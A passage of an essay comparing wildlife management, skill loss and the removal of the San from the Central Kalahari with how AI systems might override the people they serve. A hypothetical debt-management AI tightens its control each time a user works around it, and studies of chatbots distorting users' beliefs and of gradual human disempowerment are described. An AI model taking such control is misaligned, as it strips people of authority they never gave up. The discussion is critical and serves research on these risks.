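The managers also defend the free-ranging animals in the newsletter, which says that the cheetahs explored widely at first but have increasingly settled in and around Kuno over nearly two years in the wild. If so, the critics who thought the cheetahs would never stay were too pessimistic. But it also makes the early recaptures look less justified. Staff started fetching Oban back only weeks after releasing him, and experts quoted in Mongabay-India's *Questions arise about Project Cheetah as three cheetahs die in 45 days* (2023) were already saying that African cheetahs tend to make long journeys after release. His wandering may have been a phase that would have ended by itself. The managers could fairly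 answer that a cheetah wandering among villages might not live long enough to settle.

### How resistance becomes a reason for more control

The cases of Homey and Oban follow the same pattern. Managers chose a place for the animal, and it left. They treated this as a fault in the animal, so they kept the plan and used a stronger measure, which was a much longer truck ride for Homey and an enclosure for Oban. Nobody had dealt with whatever made the animal leave, so it still had the same reason to leave. Managers then took each new escape as further evidence that the animal was the problem, when they could have questioned the plan.

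The words people use make this easier. The department had labelled Homey a problem elephant before it moved him. The Statesman wrote that Oban "fled" and that staff had to "rescue" him. The Wire reported that Kuno's official Action Plan assigned a veterinary unit to manage cheetahs that strayed, were injured or came into conflict with people. When leaving the park is listed alongside being injured, sending a vet with a dart gun seems like the natural response. The plan's lead author, Y. S. Jhala, also called for quick compensation for local people, which would make it easier for them to tolerate a cheetah that had left.

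Confinement makes the pattern harder to notice, because an enclosed cheetah can't leave. Escapes fall to zero and confinement seems to have worked, but managers no longer learn whether the park is big enough or in the right place.

Managers are sometimes right to tighten control. In June 2026 a two-year-old female whom staff had released into the wild was found injured in a neighbouring district and died five days later. When a project has only a few dozen animals, bringing back one that has left may be worthwhile even if the park is to blame. Some animals are also unusually dangerous.

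Managers can't tell from a single escape whether the animal or the plan is at fault, but they can check whether other animals leave the same place and whether this one behaves the same way elsewhere. In Sri Lanka, every moved elephant left, while resident males with similar records stayed in their own ranges. Homey wandered much less at home than he did after each move. Both comparisons suggest that moving the elephants was the main problem. Officials could have noticed this after Homey's first return, or at least after his second, and avoided the third trip.

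### Moving the boundary instead of the animal

The programme to restore Mexican wolves in the American Southwest started with a rule like Kuno's and later changed it. In 1998, the US Fish and Wildlife Service began releasing captive-bred wolves inside a recovery area on the Arizona-New Mexico border. Staff were supposed to capture any wolf that settled entirely outside that area, even if it had done no harm.

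Wolves often travel a long way to find a mate and a territory, so a growing population was bound to keep breaking this rule. In 2001 a panel of biologists reviewing the programme advised the Service to let wolves settle outside the recovery area if they weren't causing problems. The Service didn't do so until 2015, when a new rule let wolves live across a much larger part of both states, as far north as Interstate 40.

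The wild population grew from about 110 at the end of 2014 to at least 286 at the end of 2024. The new rule can't account for all of this growth, because the population had already more than doubled in the five years before it, and staff were also placing captive-born pups in wild dens. Ranchers over a larger area now have to worry about losing cattle. Still, letting wolves leave did not ruin the programme, and staff no longer had to spend time catching wolves simply because they had settled elsewhere.

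The wolves now had a much bigger area to live in, but the Service still treated leaving it as the wolf's mistake. In 2023 staff twice captured a female wolf called Asha who had gone north of Interstate 40, and the second time they kept her in captivity to breed.

Kuno may be moving in the same direction. Free Press Journal mentioned tracking, but not recapture, for the cheetah that crossed the Chambal in November 2026. If officials keep tracking cheetahs that leave, they will learn where the animals want to settle, which they could not learn by bringing each one back.

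### When people leave a service

If AI systems run services that people depend on, people will usually leave less dramatically than an animal that breaks a fence. They might cancel, switch to a competitor or go back to a human adviser. They might also stay signed up but work around the system, for example by giving it false information. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that a firm can learn that something is wrong when customers leave. A firm can use this information only if it doesn't assume that the customers are the problem.

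Imagine a system that manages money for people in debt and blocks purchases it predicts they will regret. One woman starts taking out most of her wages in cash, perhaps only to pay a childminder who takes cash. The system treats this as a relapse and lowers her cash limit. She then has her wages paid into her sister's account, and the system flags her as high-risk and asks for control of that account too. Each step looks reasonable given the one before, but she has lost far more control than she agreed to give up.

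The system could have asked her, and the company could have checked how many other customers were doing the same thing. If 300 out of 1,000 customers start withdrawing cash in the first month, the limits are probably wrong. If only three do, it makes more sense to look at those three people.

People leaving a service doesn't prove that it is bad. A gambler may close his account because the service is about to stop him from losing his savings. And if hardly anyone leaves, they may just have nowhere else to go, like a cheetah in an enclosure. Departures are informative only if people have a realistic alternative and can switch to it without losing their money or records.

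## Keeping the protected able to live without the protector

A customer who has forgotten how to manage her own money may be unable to leave a service even if she has somewhere else to go. Similarly, protected animals may be healthy and numerous yet unable to live without their keepers. Wild animals learn much of what they need to know from older animals, such as where to find food in a dry year or which fights to avoid. If managers keep the young alive but separate them from the old, that knowledge can disappear within a generation, and a head count won't show the loss.

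### The orphans of Pilanesberg

Pilanesberg National Park is a fenced reserve of about 550 km² in South Africa. Managers stocked it with young elephants whose older relatives had died in the Kruger culls. Shannon, Cordes and colleagues report in *Social Disruption Impairs Predatory Threat Assessment in African Elephants* (2022) that 76 orphans under ten years old arrived between 1981 and 1993, along with two 19-year-old females. The move saved the orphans' lives, and by 2010 the park had about 200 elephants.

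But in the 1990s, elephants in the park began killing rhinos. *Role of delinquent young "orphan" male elephants in high mortality* (Slotow and van Dyk, 2001) reconstructed the deaths from old records and estimated that elephants had killed up to 49 white rhinos, with killings confirmed in 1994 and 1996 and suspected in 1992. The killers were young males in musth, a periodic state of raised testosterone and aggression in adult bulls. They had entered musth about ten years early, and their first musth lasted as long as a mature bull's.

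Rob Slotow explained the killings in a 2000 radio interview reproduced in Living on Earth's *Delinquent Elephants* (2026). A bull's first periods of musth are normally short, and he goes through them among older bulls who can beat him, so he learns to back down. The Pilanesberg bulls had never met an elephant that could beat them. Rhinos and elephants often threaten each other at waterholes, and usually one walks away. At Pilanesberg the rhinos turned away, but the elephants chased them down and attacked them with their tusks.

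In early 1998 the park brought in six bulls from Kruger, aged 25 to 35. The Mail & Guardian reported that staff kept the bulls in a pen for three days to get them used to an electric fence before releasing them. Slotow said the population settled down after about six months. Two months later the first of the Kruger bulls came into musth, and the young residents' musth periods began to shorten. The rhino killings stopped. Slotow, van Dyk and colleagues published the result in 2000 as *Older bull elephants control young males*.

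This was not a controlled experiment. The killings had come in clusters, so a quiet spell could have been luck, and *Risk and Ethical Concerns of Hunting Male Elephant* (Burke, Page and colleagues, 2008) reports that hunters had shot at least one bull in the park in 1996. But musth normally gets longer as a young bull ages, and at Pilanesberg it got shorter soon after the older bulls arrived, which is good evidence for Slotow's explanation. The University of Exeter's *Wise old elephants keep the young calm* also reports that aggression among 281 males in a national park in Botswana was higher when fewer older males were present.

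Slotow still defended the original decision to move the orphans, since they would otherwise have died in the culls. He thought the mistake was to move only the young. By 2000 Kruger was sending out complete herds of females, along with older bulls. The remedy at Pilanesberg depended on another park still having older bulls to spare.

### What the females had missed

The orphaned females had also grown up without elders, but the effects on them were harder to see. When an elephant family hears a threat, its members bunch together, which protects the calves but interrupts feeding. A good matriarch, the oldest female and leader of the family, saves this response for serious threats. In *Effects of social disruption in elephants persist decades after culling*, Shannon, Slotow and colleagues (2013) tested how well families judged threats at Pilanesberg and at Amboseli National Park in Kenya, where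 about 1,500 elephants live in largely undisturbed families.

The team parked a vehicle 100 m from a family and played the call of a female elephant through a loudspeaker. In one experiment, the caller was a regular companion of the family, a less familiar elephant from the same park, or a stranger from the other park. In a second experiment, the team altered recordings so that the same stranger sounded 15, 25, 35, 45 or 55 years old. Older females outrank younger ones, so an older stranger is a greater threat. For the 2022 study, researchers played the roars of one lion or three in the same two parks.

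| What differed between recordings | Playbacks at Amboseli and Pilanesberg | Amboseli families | Pilanesberg families |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well the family knew the caller | 84 and 57 | Bunched more often for strangers from the other park | No clear difference |
| How old the caller sounded | 81 and 52 | Bunched more often for older callers | No difference |
| One lion or three | 40 and 53 | Bunched more often and faster for three | No clear difference |

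The result for the caller's age is the most convincing. At Amboseli, every extra ten years in the caller's apparent age roughly doubled the odds that the family would bunch, while at Pilanesberg age made no difference. Shannon and colleagues compared the two parks directly and found that the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. Amboseli had some older matriarchs, but the result held when the team left out those aged 48 and over.

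The other two results are weaker than they look in the table. Pilanesberg families also bunched somewhat more for three lions than for one, but not consistently enough to rule out chance. The published margins of error are wide enough that the two parks might not differ on this test or on the test with familiar and unfamiliar callers.

The Pilanesberg elephants did respond to lions, bunching in 57% of the lion playbacks, compared with 40% at Amboseli. They seem to have treated too many things as serious threats, which would leave them less time to feed.

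With only two parks, any other difference between them could also explain the results. Even if the orphans' history is the cause, the experiments can't separate the effect of growing up without elders from the trauma of watching their families die. The distinction matters to a protector because a gentler capture of calves alone might have prevented damage from the trauma, but not damage from growing up without elders.

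### How much elephants learn from each other

*Knowledge transmission, culture and the consequences of social disruption in wild elephants* (Bates, Fishlock and colleagues, 2025) reviews 95 papers on elephant groups that had lost members. The evidence that elders matter is fairly strong, at least for African savannah elephants, which 81 of the papers cover. Families with older matriarchs are better at telling companions from strangers, respond better to predators, and keep more calves alive in droughts.

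The evidence that young elephants learn from elders is much weaker. Captive savannah elephants that watched another elephant work a feeding device did not copy its method, although watching may have drawn their attention to the right spot. An older matriarch is also larger and higher-ranking, so her family may do well because it gets the best food and water, not because of what she knows. Some of the better evidence for learning comes from calf survival. First-time mothers lose more calves, but a first-time mother's age and size make no difference to whether her calf survives, which suggests that mothers have to learn how to raise a calf.

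The review also complicates the idea that orphaned herds are crippled, since many of the herds that managers founded with orphans in South Africa grew exponentially. Bates and colleagues point out that these herds live in small fenced reserves with artificial waterholes, so a young matriarch has little need to know where to find water in a drought. If that is right, the waterholes make it hard to see what the herd doesn't know, and the missing knowledge would matter only if someone took down the fence and switched off the pumps.

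*Identifying the Effects of Social Disruption through Translocation on African Elephants* (Garaï, Boult and Zitzer, 2023) directly compares two herds that lived near each other at Pongola, a private South African reserve. One was founded by five orphans and the other by two transplanted families. Five of the orphans' 24 calves died by the age of two (21%), against seven of the families' 78 (9%), but with so few deaths, the difference could be chance. The orphans' herd split up more often and for longer, typically for about two days at a time compared with about one. But its members also spent more time touching, greeting and playing with each other than the families did, although the researchers had expected them to spend less.

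### Bighorn sheep in unfamiliar mountains

Migration is a clearer case of learned knowledge. Hunting and disease wiped out many bighorn sheep herds in the American West in the late 1800s, and managers later restocked the empty ranges with sheep from herds that still migrated. Jesmer, Merkle and colleagues used these relocations as a natural experiment in *Is ungulate migration culturally transmitted?* (2018). If sheep inherit the urge and the ability to migrate, the transplanted ones should have migrated in their new ranges.

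The team put GPS collars on 129 sheep from four herds that were more than 200 years old, and on 80 sheep that managers had just moved. In the old herds, 65% to 100% of the sheep migrated. Only seven of the 80 transplanted sheep migrated. All seven had joined herds that managers had re-established about 30 years earlier, so they may have followed the residents.

Sheep migrate to keep up with fresh plants, which sprout at different times in different places. Jesmer and colleagues scored how well each sheep timed its movements, on a scale from an imaginary sheep that wandered at random to one that knew exactly when every patch would be at its best. Sheep in the old herds scored about twice as high as transplanted ones. The team then added 58 more sheep and 189 moose from populations between about 10 and 110 years old. The longer a population had lived in a place, the better its members tracked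 the plants and the more of them migrated. These changes took decades, or several generations at about seven years each.

Fright from capture can't explain a rise in migration that continues for decades, though it might be another reason a sheep stays put. It is harder to rule out that the old herds are unusual, because herds with poor routes may have died out long ago, leaving only the best migrants to study. Still, a purely genetic explanation is unlikely, because the transplanted sheep came from migratory herds and mostly failed to migrate.

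The sheep rebuilt what they had lost, without help from people. But a manager who checked on them after five years would have found living sheep and could easily have concluded that the restocking had worked.

### A song that survives only in zoos

Some skills may not come back without help. The regent honeyeater is an Australian songbird with fewer than 250 adults left in the wild. A young male learns his song from older males during his first year and keeps it for life. Crates, Appleby and colleagues (2025), in *Conserving avian vocal culture*, describe how the zoo population, which began with nestlings in 1995, lost the wild song. Keepers housed the young males together once they were independent. With no wild-singing adults to learn from, the males apparently copied each other and grew up singing something like a juvenile's babble.

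Zoos released 285 birds in the state of Victoria between 2001 and 2020, but most zoo-bred birds failed to set up a territory or pair with a wild mate. Differences between zoo and wild songs may be part of the reason. *Zoo-bred female birds prefer songs of zoo-bred males* found that zoo-bred females were no more likely to approach a loudspeaker for zoo songs than for wild ones, but those that did approach came closer and stayed longer for zoo songs. In the wild, males with unusual songs were less likely to have a mate, but they also tended to live where females were scarce.

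In *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird*, Appleby, Langmore and colleagues (2026) set out to teach zoo birds the song most common in the Blue Mountains, near Sydney, where the zoos now release them. Only two males in the zoo population, both from the wild, could sing it. In the first year, the team played recordings to one group and housed a single wild male with 13 young males. None of the young birds learned the song. The tutor had arrived late and was overwhelmed by the young birds practising around him.

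The next year the team put only four young males with each tutor and also played them recordings, and eight birds learned the song. Groups that heard only recordings again failed to learn it. In the third year four of the successful pupils became tutors, and another 19 young males learned the song. By the end, 32 males were singing the wild song, 42% of all males in the zoo population.

Meanwhile, wild males had switched by 2021 to a simpler song with half the syllables, so only the zoo birds still know the full version. Appleby and colleagues accept that a released male singing the full song might at first find it harder to attract a wild female. They still prefer to teach it, because the shorter song may be a product of the population's decline. But Crates and colleagues report that males with the shorter song do less badly than they used to, now that it is common. If they are right, the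 zoos may be preserving a tradition that wild birds no longer need.

How the tutored birds fare in the wild should help to settle this. The Star's *Teaching the tune of survival* (2026) reports that the researchers plan to follow them and to see whether wild chicks pick up the song. Taronga's *Regent Honeyeater study* found that, among the 285 birds released in Victoria, those that had heard wild song in their aviaries had a 75% chance of surviving, compared with 63% for the rest. This looks encouraging but proves little, because those birds were released before any zoo-bred male had learned to sing the wild song properly. Something else about their upbringing may explain the difference.

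### Doctors working without AI again

People can also lose skills when a machine takes over part of a task. Some of the most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021 and then used it only on some dates. The team compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

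The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before they began using the software, and in 22.4% of 648 patients they examined without it afterwards. The drop is 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the software's prompts become less attentive when it is off.

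The study's obvious weakness is that many things can change from one season to the next. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have missed more adenomas because they were busier. Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Trials have mostly found that such software raises detection, so the patients or the working conditions had probably changed too. Deskilling may still explain some of the drop, but the study can't show how much.

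The study also tested doctors who had learned the skill before the software existed. In the animal cases, the knowledge disappeared because the young grew up without it, not because adults forgot it. The closer human parallel would be doctors who have trained with the software from their first day, and a study of experienced doctors provides little evidence about them.

An experiment with students gives some idea of what could happen. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse in the exam that followed, when nobody had AI. Another group used a version that gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of full answers. They did even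 better in practice, and about as well in the exam as students who had no AI during practice.

### Letting a chatbot decide

People can stop exercising judgement about their own lives, as well as skills with right answers, such as finding adenomas and solving equations. For *Who's in Charge?*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an AI model to classify about 1.5 million conversations that people had with the company's chatbot, Claude, during one week in December 2025.

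They count a person as disempowered in a given situation to the extent that she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that are not really her own, or acts against her own values. A conversation has disempowerment potential if it could push her toward any of these. For example, Claude might confirm a user's suspicion that someone is persecuting her, declare that her partner is toxic, or write a break-up message that she sends word for word.

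About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, one in 2,100 to distort value judgements, and one in 6,000 to distort actions. Even at the lowest of these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have nearly 17,000 such conversations daily. Milder potential appeared in roughly one conversation in 50 to 70. Rates were highest in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not establish why.

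Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than others. Approval fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted on Claude's judgement or used its script, and some of these users said they regretted it. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations highly. A company that trained on these ratings could therefore make the problem worse, much as OpenAI did with flattery.

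A conversation with the potential for harm may not cause any, and a transcript can't show what the user would have decided alone. Someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message may know exactly what she wants to say but dislike writing, or she may have stopped working out what she wants to say, and the conversation could look identical in either case.

### When institutions stop needing people

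*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people control them by voting and spending, and partly because these systems need people to run. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and on soldiers who are willing to obey has a reason to keep its people educated and fairly content. That reason weakens if AI systems do most of the work.

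This can happen without anyone intending it and without any AI system rebelling. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose business to one that doesn't. As wages shrink, people's spending has less influence on what companies make, and companies have more money to spend on influencing governments. People might have been able to stop the process early on, but by the time they object, they may have little bargaining power left.

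Many states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes are unresponsive to their citizens, which is some evidence for the argument. But Norway has a great deal of oil and is one of the world's most democratic countries. It already had strong institutions when it found the oil, which suggests that institutions that are already strong can outlast the need for people's labour.

Another reply is that people will remain necessary. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and checking AI systems. They also argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly, which leaves time to adjust. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that people will have nothing to contribute. But people can check an AI system's work only if they understand it, and a supervisor who approves whatever the system proposes is employed but has no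 control. The reply is therefore weakest in fields where people have stopped practising.

### Telling delegation from lost ability

Much delegation is harmless. Most people in rich countries could not grow enough food to live on, and few are worse off for it, because farmers can and shops are reliable. Losing an ability is dangerous mainly when people might need it again before they could recover it.

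Suppose an AI system runs a town's water supply, and the reservoir holds enough water for 12 hours. The town can safely leave the work to the system if the staff could get the plant running by hand in six hours, but not if they would need three days after five years without practice, even if the water has never stopped. To find out how long the staff would need, the town has to switch the system off on a quiet afternoon, with someone ready to switch it back on, and time them.

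A good test of this kind needs a measurement from before the help began. Without one, nobody can tell whether people who do badly alone have lost an ability or never had it. The colonoscopy study had a baseline, but the patients and workload changed when the software was introduced. Hospitals could avoid that problem by testing doctors on recorded colonoscopies in which experts have already identified the adenomas. The same doctors could review comparable recordings before they get the software and every six months afterwards, at no risk to patients. Some doctors would get the software a year later than others, to show how much scores change without it.

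If scores fall, the next step is to see how quickly they recover with practice. A doctor who is back to normal after a week of working unaided has only become rusty. Trainees need a separate test, because they may never have learned the skill. A hospital could train some of them with the software from the start and others without it for the first year, then compare how well the two groups work without it.

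People's judgement about their own lives is harder to test because there is no agreed right answer. A chatbot could occasionally ask a user what she thinks before giving its own view, and a company could check, with her consent, whether her answers get shorter or vaguer over the months. Such a change might only mean that she is tired of the question, so researchers would also have to ask her how she makes decisions when she isn't using the chatbot.

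Protectors should also count the people who could still teach an ability if everyone else lost it. The honeyeater project started with two singers, and it succeeded only after the team stopped giving one of them 13 pupils. A hospital may still score well on average even if every doctor under 40 depends on the software and only three older colleagues can train anyone to work without it. When those three retire, the hospital will have no one left to teach that skill.

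## When the protected can speak: people in conservation areas

The doctors in that hospital could warn its managers that a skill was dying out, which no honeyeater can do. If speech were enough to stop a powerful protector from overriding people, they would have much less to fear from it than animals do. Conservation provides some evidence, because governments have often moved people out of nature reserves, and those people objected in meetings and in court. One of the best-documented cases is in Botswana.

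### A reserve for wildlife and for people

The Central Kalahari Game Reserve covers 52,000 km² of dry country, larger than Denmark. The San, hunter-gatherers whom older documents call Bushmen, lived there long before British officials created the reserve in 1961. *Roy Sesana, Keiwa Setlhobogwa and Others v the Attorney General*, a 2006 judgment of the High Court of Botswana, quotes an official document from February 1961 that gives the reserve's purpose as "to protect the food supplies of the existing Bushmen" from white farmers and visiting poachers. However, the legal notice that created the reserve called it a game reserve and did not mention the San. In 1963, regulations required everyone except the San who lived there to get a permit before entering.

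Over time the residents came to rely on boreholes, gardens and goats. In 1985 the government decided that this more settled life no longer fitted the reserve's purpose, according to a United Nations expert's report archived by the rights group CESR. Under a 1986 policy, officials were to encourage residents to leave but not force them. The government moved many of them to new villages outside the reserve in 1997, and most of the rest in 2002.

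*Botswana bushmen win legal rights land* reports that the government gave two main reasons for moving the San: it thought their presence interfered with conservation, and the new villages gave them better access to clinics and schools. Only the second reason is paternalistic, because the first sacrifices the San's interests for the sake of wildlife. Mongabay's *Botswana honors 97-year-old who fought eviction of Indigenous people in Kalahari* (2026) notes that the government also found it hard to provide services in such a remote place.

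The point about services was fair. When the judges toured the area in July 2004, the village of New Xade had a large primary school and a clinic with a maternity ward, while the settlements inside the reserve had terrible roads and hardly any water. The conservation argument looks weaker. At the trial, a vet testified for the government that livestock could pass diseases to wild animals. But Justice Maruping Dibotelo, who mostly sided with the government, found that nobody had given the residents this reason when asking them to leave.

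Many San suspected that the government wanted the land for diamonds. Their lawyer told the court that this was not part of their case, and the judges found only an abandoned prospecting site at Gope. A company opened a diamond mine there in 2014, so the suspicion was reasonable, though the mine doesn't show why the government acted 12 years earlier.

The residents had many chances to speak. Over two years they helped the wildlife department draft a plan that set aside zones in the reserve for their use, although they say the department later reversed it. In August 2001 an assistant minister came to the settlement of Molapo to announce the end of government services. According to one witness, the residents told the assistant minister that she could take her services away and they would live on their crops.

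Around March 2002, officials ordered staff to seal the borehole at Mothomelo, another settlement, and to remove the water tanks from every settlement. The government also stopped food rations and hunting licences, though it kept taking children to school. Two years later the judges saw a solar-powered borehole in the reserve still pumping water for wildlife.

### What the judges decided

Roy Sesana, a San leader, and more than 240 other residents went to court in February 2002. The trial took 130 days, and the three judges issued separate judgments on 13 December 2006.

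| Question | Dibotelo | Dow | Phumaphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the government break the law by ending services? | No | Yes | No |
| Must it restore them? | No | Yes | No |
| Had the residents lawfully occupied their settlements? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did it take that land from them forcibly or wrongly, without their consent? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Was refusing them hunting licences unlawful? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
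| Was that refusal also unconstitutional? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Was it unlawful and unconstitutional to keep them out unless they had permits? | No | Yes | Yes |

Dibotelo reasoned that the state owned the land and could decide who entered it. He thought the residents had given up their places in the reserve when they accepted money and new plots, and that they must have known this. He read the 1961 notice literally, as creating only a game reserve. But he found the refusal of hunting licences unlawful, because the wildlife department had stopped issuing them without hearing the people who depended on them.

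Justice Mpaphi Phumaphi read the same history differently, concluding from the officials' letters that the reserve was meant to be a home for the San as well as for wildlife. He found no proof that anyone had agreed to give up the right to return. Most of those who moved signed with a thumbprint, nobody had explained any such terms to them, and some took the compensation and went straight home. He also held that stopping both food rations and hunting licences amounted to condemning the remaining residents to starvation, and so violated their right to life.

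Justice Unity Dow said the government "did not inquire into the consequences of the relocation", which had turned some wives against their husbands and some children against their families, according to Cultural Survival's *Botswana Court Rules in Favor of the San*. She was the only judge who would have ordered the government to restore the services.

The residents had therefore won the right to live in the reserve, but not the right to government water there. Mines and Communities' *Botswana Bushmen win court case about land* reports that the government's chief lawyer stressed this after the ruling. Activists said that more than 1,000 people wanted to go back. The government applied the judgment only to the 189 applicants still party to the case, and still required permits from others.

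The San's legal position was also weaker than it looked. *Days of Basarwa in CKGR numbered* (Charles, 2022) reports that barely a week before the judgment, and without the judges' knowledge, an amendment had removed a key clause supporting the San's case from the constitution.

### Water, and a burial

People who returned had to fetch water from outside or live on what they could find. Some asked to reopen the sealed borehole at their own expense, and the government refused. In the case that followed, the residents lost in the High Court and then won in the Court of Appeal on 27 January 2011 (Dinokopila, 2011). The government strongly denied that it had cut off the water to stop people from returning.

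The appeal judges called the government's treatment of the San "degrading" and ordered it to pay the San's legal costs, according to JURIST's *Botswana appeals court grants water rights to Bushmen* (2011). They let the residents reopen the old borehole, sink new ones and bring in drilling equipment. The government could also no longer deny entry permits to outsiders who wanted to help, according to Peaceful Societies, a website about nonviolent cultures. Later that year a drilling team got water flowing at 800 to 1,000 litres an hour, but at only one community.

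The right to live in the reserve had not brought residents any water in more than four years. A second, more specific right did so fairly quickly, because a charity was willing to pay for the drilling and the government only had to allow it. People with the same right but no outside donor could have remained without water.

Courts did not always help the San. When Pitseng Gaoberekwe died in December 2021, his family wanted to bury him at Metsiamanong, his ancestral settlement in the reserve. The government refused because he had not been living there when he died, and it won in court. His body lay in a mortuary for three years. He was buried at Metsiamanong on 10 December 2024, just after an election brought in a new government.

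*Gov't concedes Gaoberekwe burial ruling sets precedent, framing it as restorative justice* (Rasaka, 2026) reports that ministers later told Parliament they had used a court rule that lets the winner of a case abandon the judgment to allow the burial. They called this "administrative mercy". It was a decent thing to do, but the family still had no right to the burial, and a less sympathetic government could refuse the next one.

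### The position in 2026

The new president, Duma Boko, had been one of the San's lawyers in the 2006 case. On 9 November 2026, after a committee he had set up in February 2025 delivered its report, he announced plans to return all 52,000 km² of the reserve to Indigenous communities. The state-run DailyNews gives no date for the transfer and describes no new law.

Advocates for the San welcomed the plan, but some conservationists did not. In allAfrica's *Botswana* (2026), Joseph Mbaiwa, a professor at the Okavango Research Institute, warns that other groups will claim other parks, and that towns inside reserves would damage wildlife and tourism. He also asks whether anyone has counted how many San want to return, since many now keep livestock elsewhere. That is a good question, and a survey could answer it. He is also right that other groups will make claims, but that is a weak objection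 if their claims are just. Mmegi's *Ditshiping residents plead for Boko's attention* describes a village that the government moved in 1982 to enlarge Moremi Game Reserve. Its residents wrote to Boko in December 2025 and were still asking for his attention the next year.

In late November 2026, Indigenous leaders gave Botswana's government a declaration calling for land titles, two reserved seats in Parliament and the power to consent to projects on their land. Rasaka (2026) reports in *Indigenous leaders press Botswana on recognition and land rights* that they also want officials to stop using "Basarwa", the usual word for the San in Botswana. According to allAfrica, President Boko promised careful consultation and said a proposed Constitutional Court could hear some of their grievances.

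Sesana, now 97, received an honorary doctorate in October. The San have gained a great deal since 2002, but much of their recent progress happened because their former lawyer won an election, which few protected populations can expect.

### People who cannot be asked

Some people in protected areas have no way to take part in a consultation. In October 2025 the campaign group Survival International counted at least 196 Indigenous peoples and groups who avoid contact with outsiders, most of them in the Brazilian Amazon. It estimated that half could disappear within ten years unless governments and companies changed course. This is a campaigner's forecast, but loggers, miners and ranchers are certainly moving into many of the areas where these groups live.

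Brazil used to send teams with gifts to draw isolated groups out. Many of the people they contacted died of flu, measles and other diseases to which they had little immunity. In 1987 the government switched to leaving these groups alone unless they sought contact or faced an emergency. Officials now protect them by mapping their land and keeping outsiders away.

The anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill challenged this policy in *Protecting isolated tribes*, an editorial in *Science* in June 2015. They argued that isolation rarely lasts, because outsiders get in even where the law forbids it, and that very small groups may die out even if nobody attacks them. Accidental contact is the most dangerous kind, because no doctor is there to treat the infections that loggers and other outsiders bring. Hill had also interviewed people who had come out of isolation, and concluded that fear of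 being killed or enslaved had kept many of them hidden. On this view, they had not made an informed choice to refuse contact. Walker and Hill therefore wanted governments to plan contact in advance, with medical teams that would stay long enough to treat the diseases that follow.

Related research gives them some support. Hamilton, Walker and Kesler (2014) studied 238 Indigenous populations in Brazil and found that those that lost many people around the time of contact usually grew in later decades. But the researchers could only study populations that had survived. Suppose outsiders contact ten groups, three die out, and the other seven lose half their people and then recover. Researchers who studied only those seven would find recovery every time.

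Survival International's director, Stephen Corry, called the proposal dangerous. He argued that isolated peoples can do well if governments keep invaders off their land, and that declaring them doomed helps those who want the land. Olimpio Guajajara is one of the Indigenous guards who patrol a forest in Brazil that his people share with an uncontacted group. He said they would not allow controlled contact because it would lead to another genocide. FENAMAD, an Indigenous federation in south-eastern Peru, also defends isolation as a choice that outsiders must respect.

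Isolated people sometimes make that choice fairly clear. One man in the Brazilian state of Rondônia, the last of his people, lived alone for at least 26 years. In 2005 he shot an arrow at a government agent who came too close, and afterwards officials mostly watched from a distance and left him tools and seeds. He died in 2022, apparently of natural causes. The arrow is good evidence that he didn't want contact that day, but weaker evidence about whether he would have wanted antibiotics, because nobody could tell him what they were.

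Much of the disagreement depends on whether a government can keep intruders out. Initiating contact risks many lives for a benefit nobody has asked for if the government can, but if it can't, contact will probably happen anyway, and having no doctors ready would be reckless. In Peru, the Mashco Piro have repeatedly appeared near logging concessions, and in 2024 they killed loggers with arrows. But a government that can't guard a boundary may also fail to run a medical mission for years in the same forest, which is a serious problem for Walker and Hill's plan.

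Officials can prepare for contact with isolated groups and still let the groups decide when it happens. In June 2014 a few young people from one such group chose to approach a village in the Brazilian state of Acre, and they caught flu. A medical team reached them in time to treat them, and no deaths were reported.

### Consultation, consent and veto

Governments often say that they have "involved" people in a decision, which can mean three very different powers.

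**Consultation** obliges the protector to ask people and consider what they say, but the protector can then go ahead even if they object. In 2006 the San's own lawyers conceded that a decision-maker may reject the views of those he consults if he has properly taken them into account.

**Consent** means that the protector may not start until people agree. If they say nothing, the answer is no.

A **veto** is the power to stop something that would otherwise go ahead. If nobody uses it, the protector may proceed, so it helps only people who know what is planned and can object in time.

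The difference between consent and a veto matters most for people who can't answer. Requiring consent keeps outsiders away from an isolated group, whereas giving the group only a veto would let outsiders in unless the group somehow objected.

International standards use the phrase free, prior and informed consent. Consent is free if nobody has threatened, bribed or pressured people into it, and prior if they give it before anyone approves the project, while they can still change the plans. It is informed if they understand, in their own language, what will happen, what could go wrong and whether the project can be undone. They decide through their own institutions and may refuse.

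Based on Phumaphi's findings, the 2002 removals fell well short of free and informed consent. People whose food and water supplies were about to stop were not choosing freely, and they were not well informed if nobody told them that accepting five cattle or 15 goats meant giving up their home.

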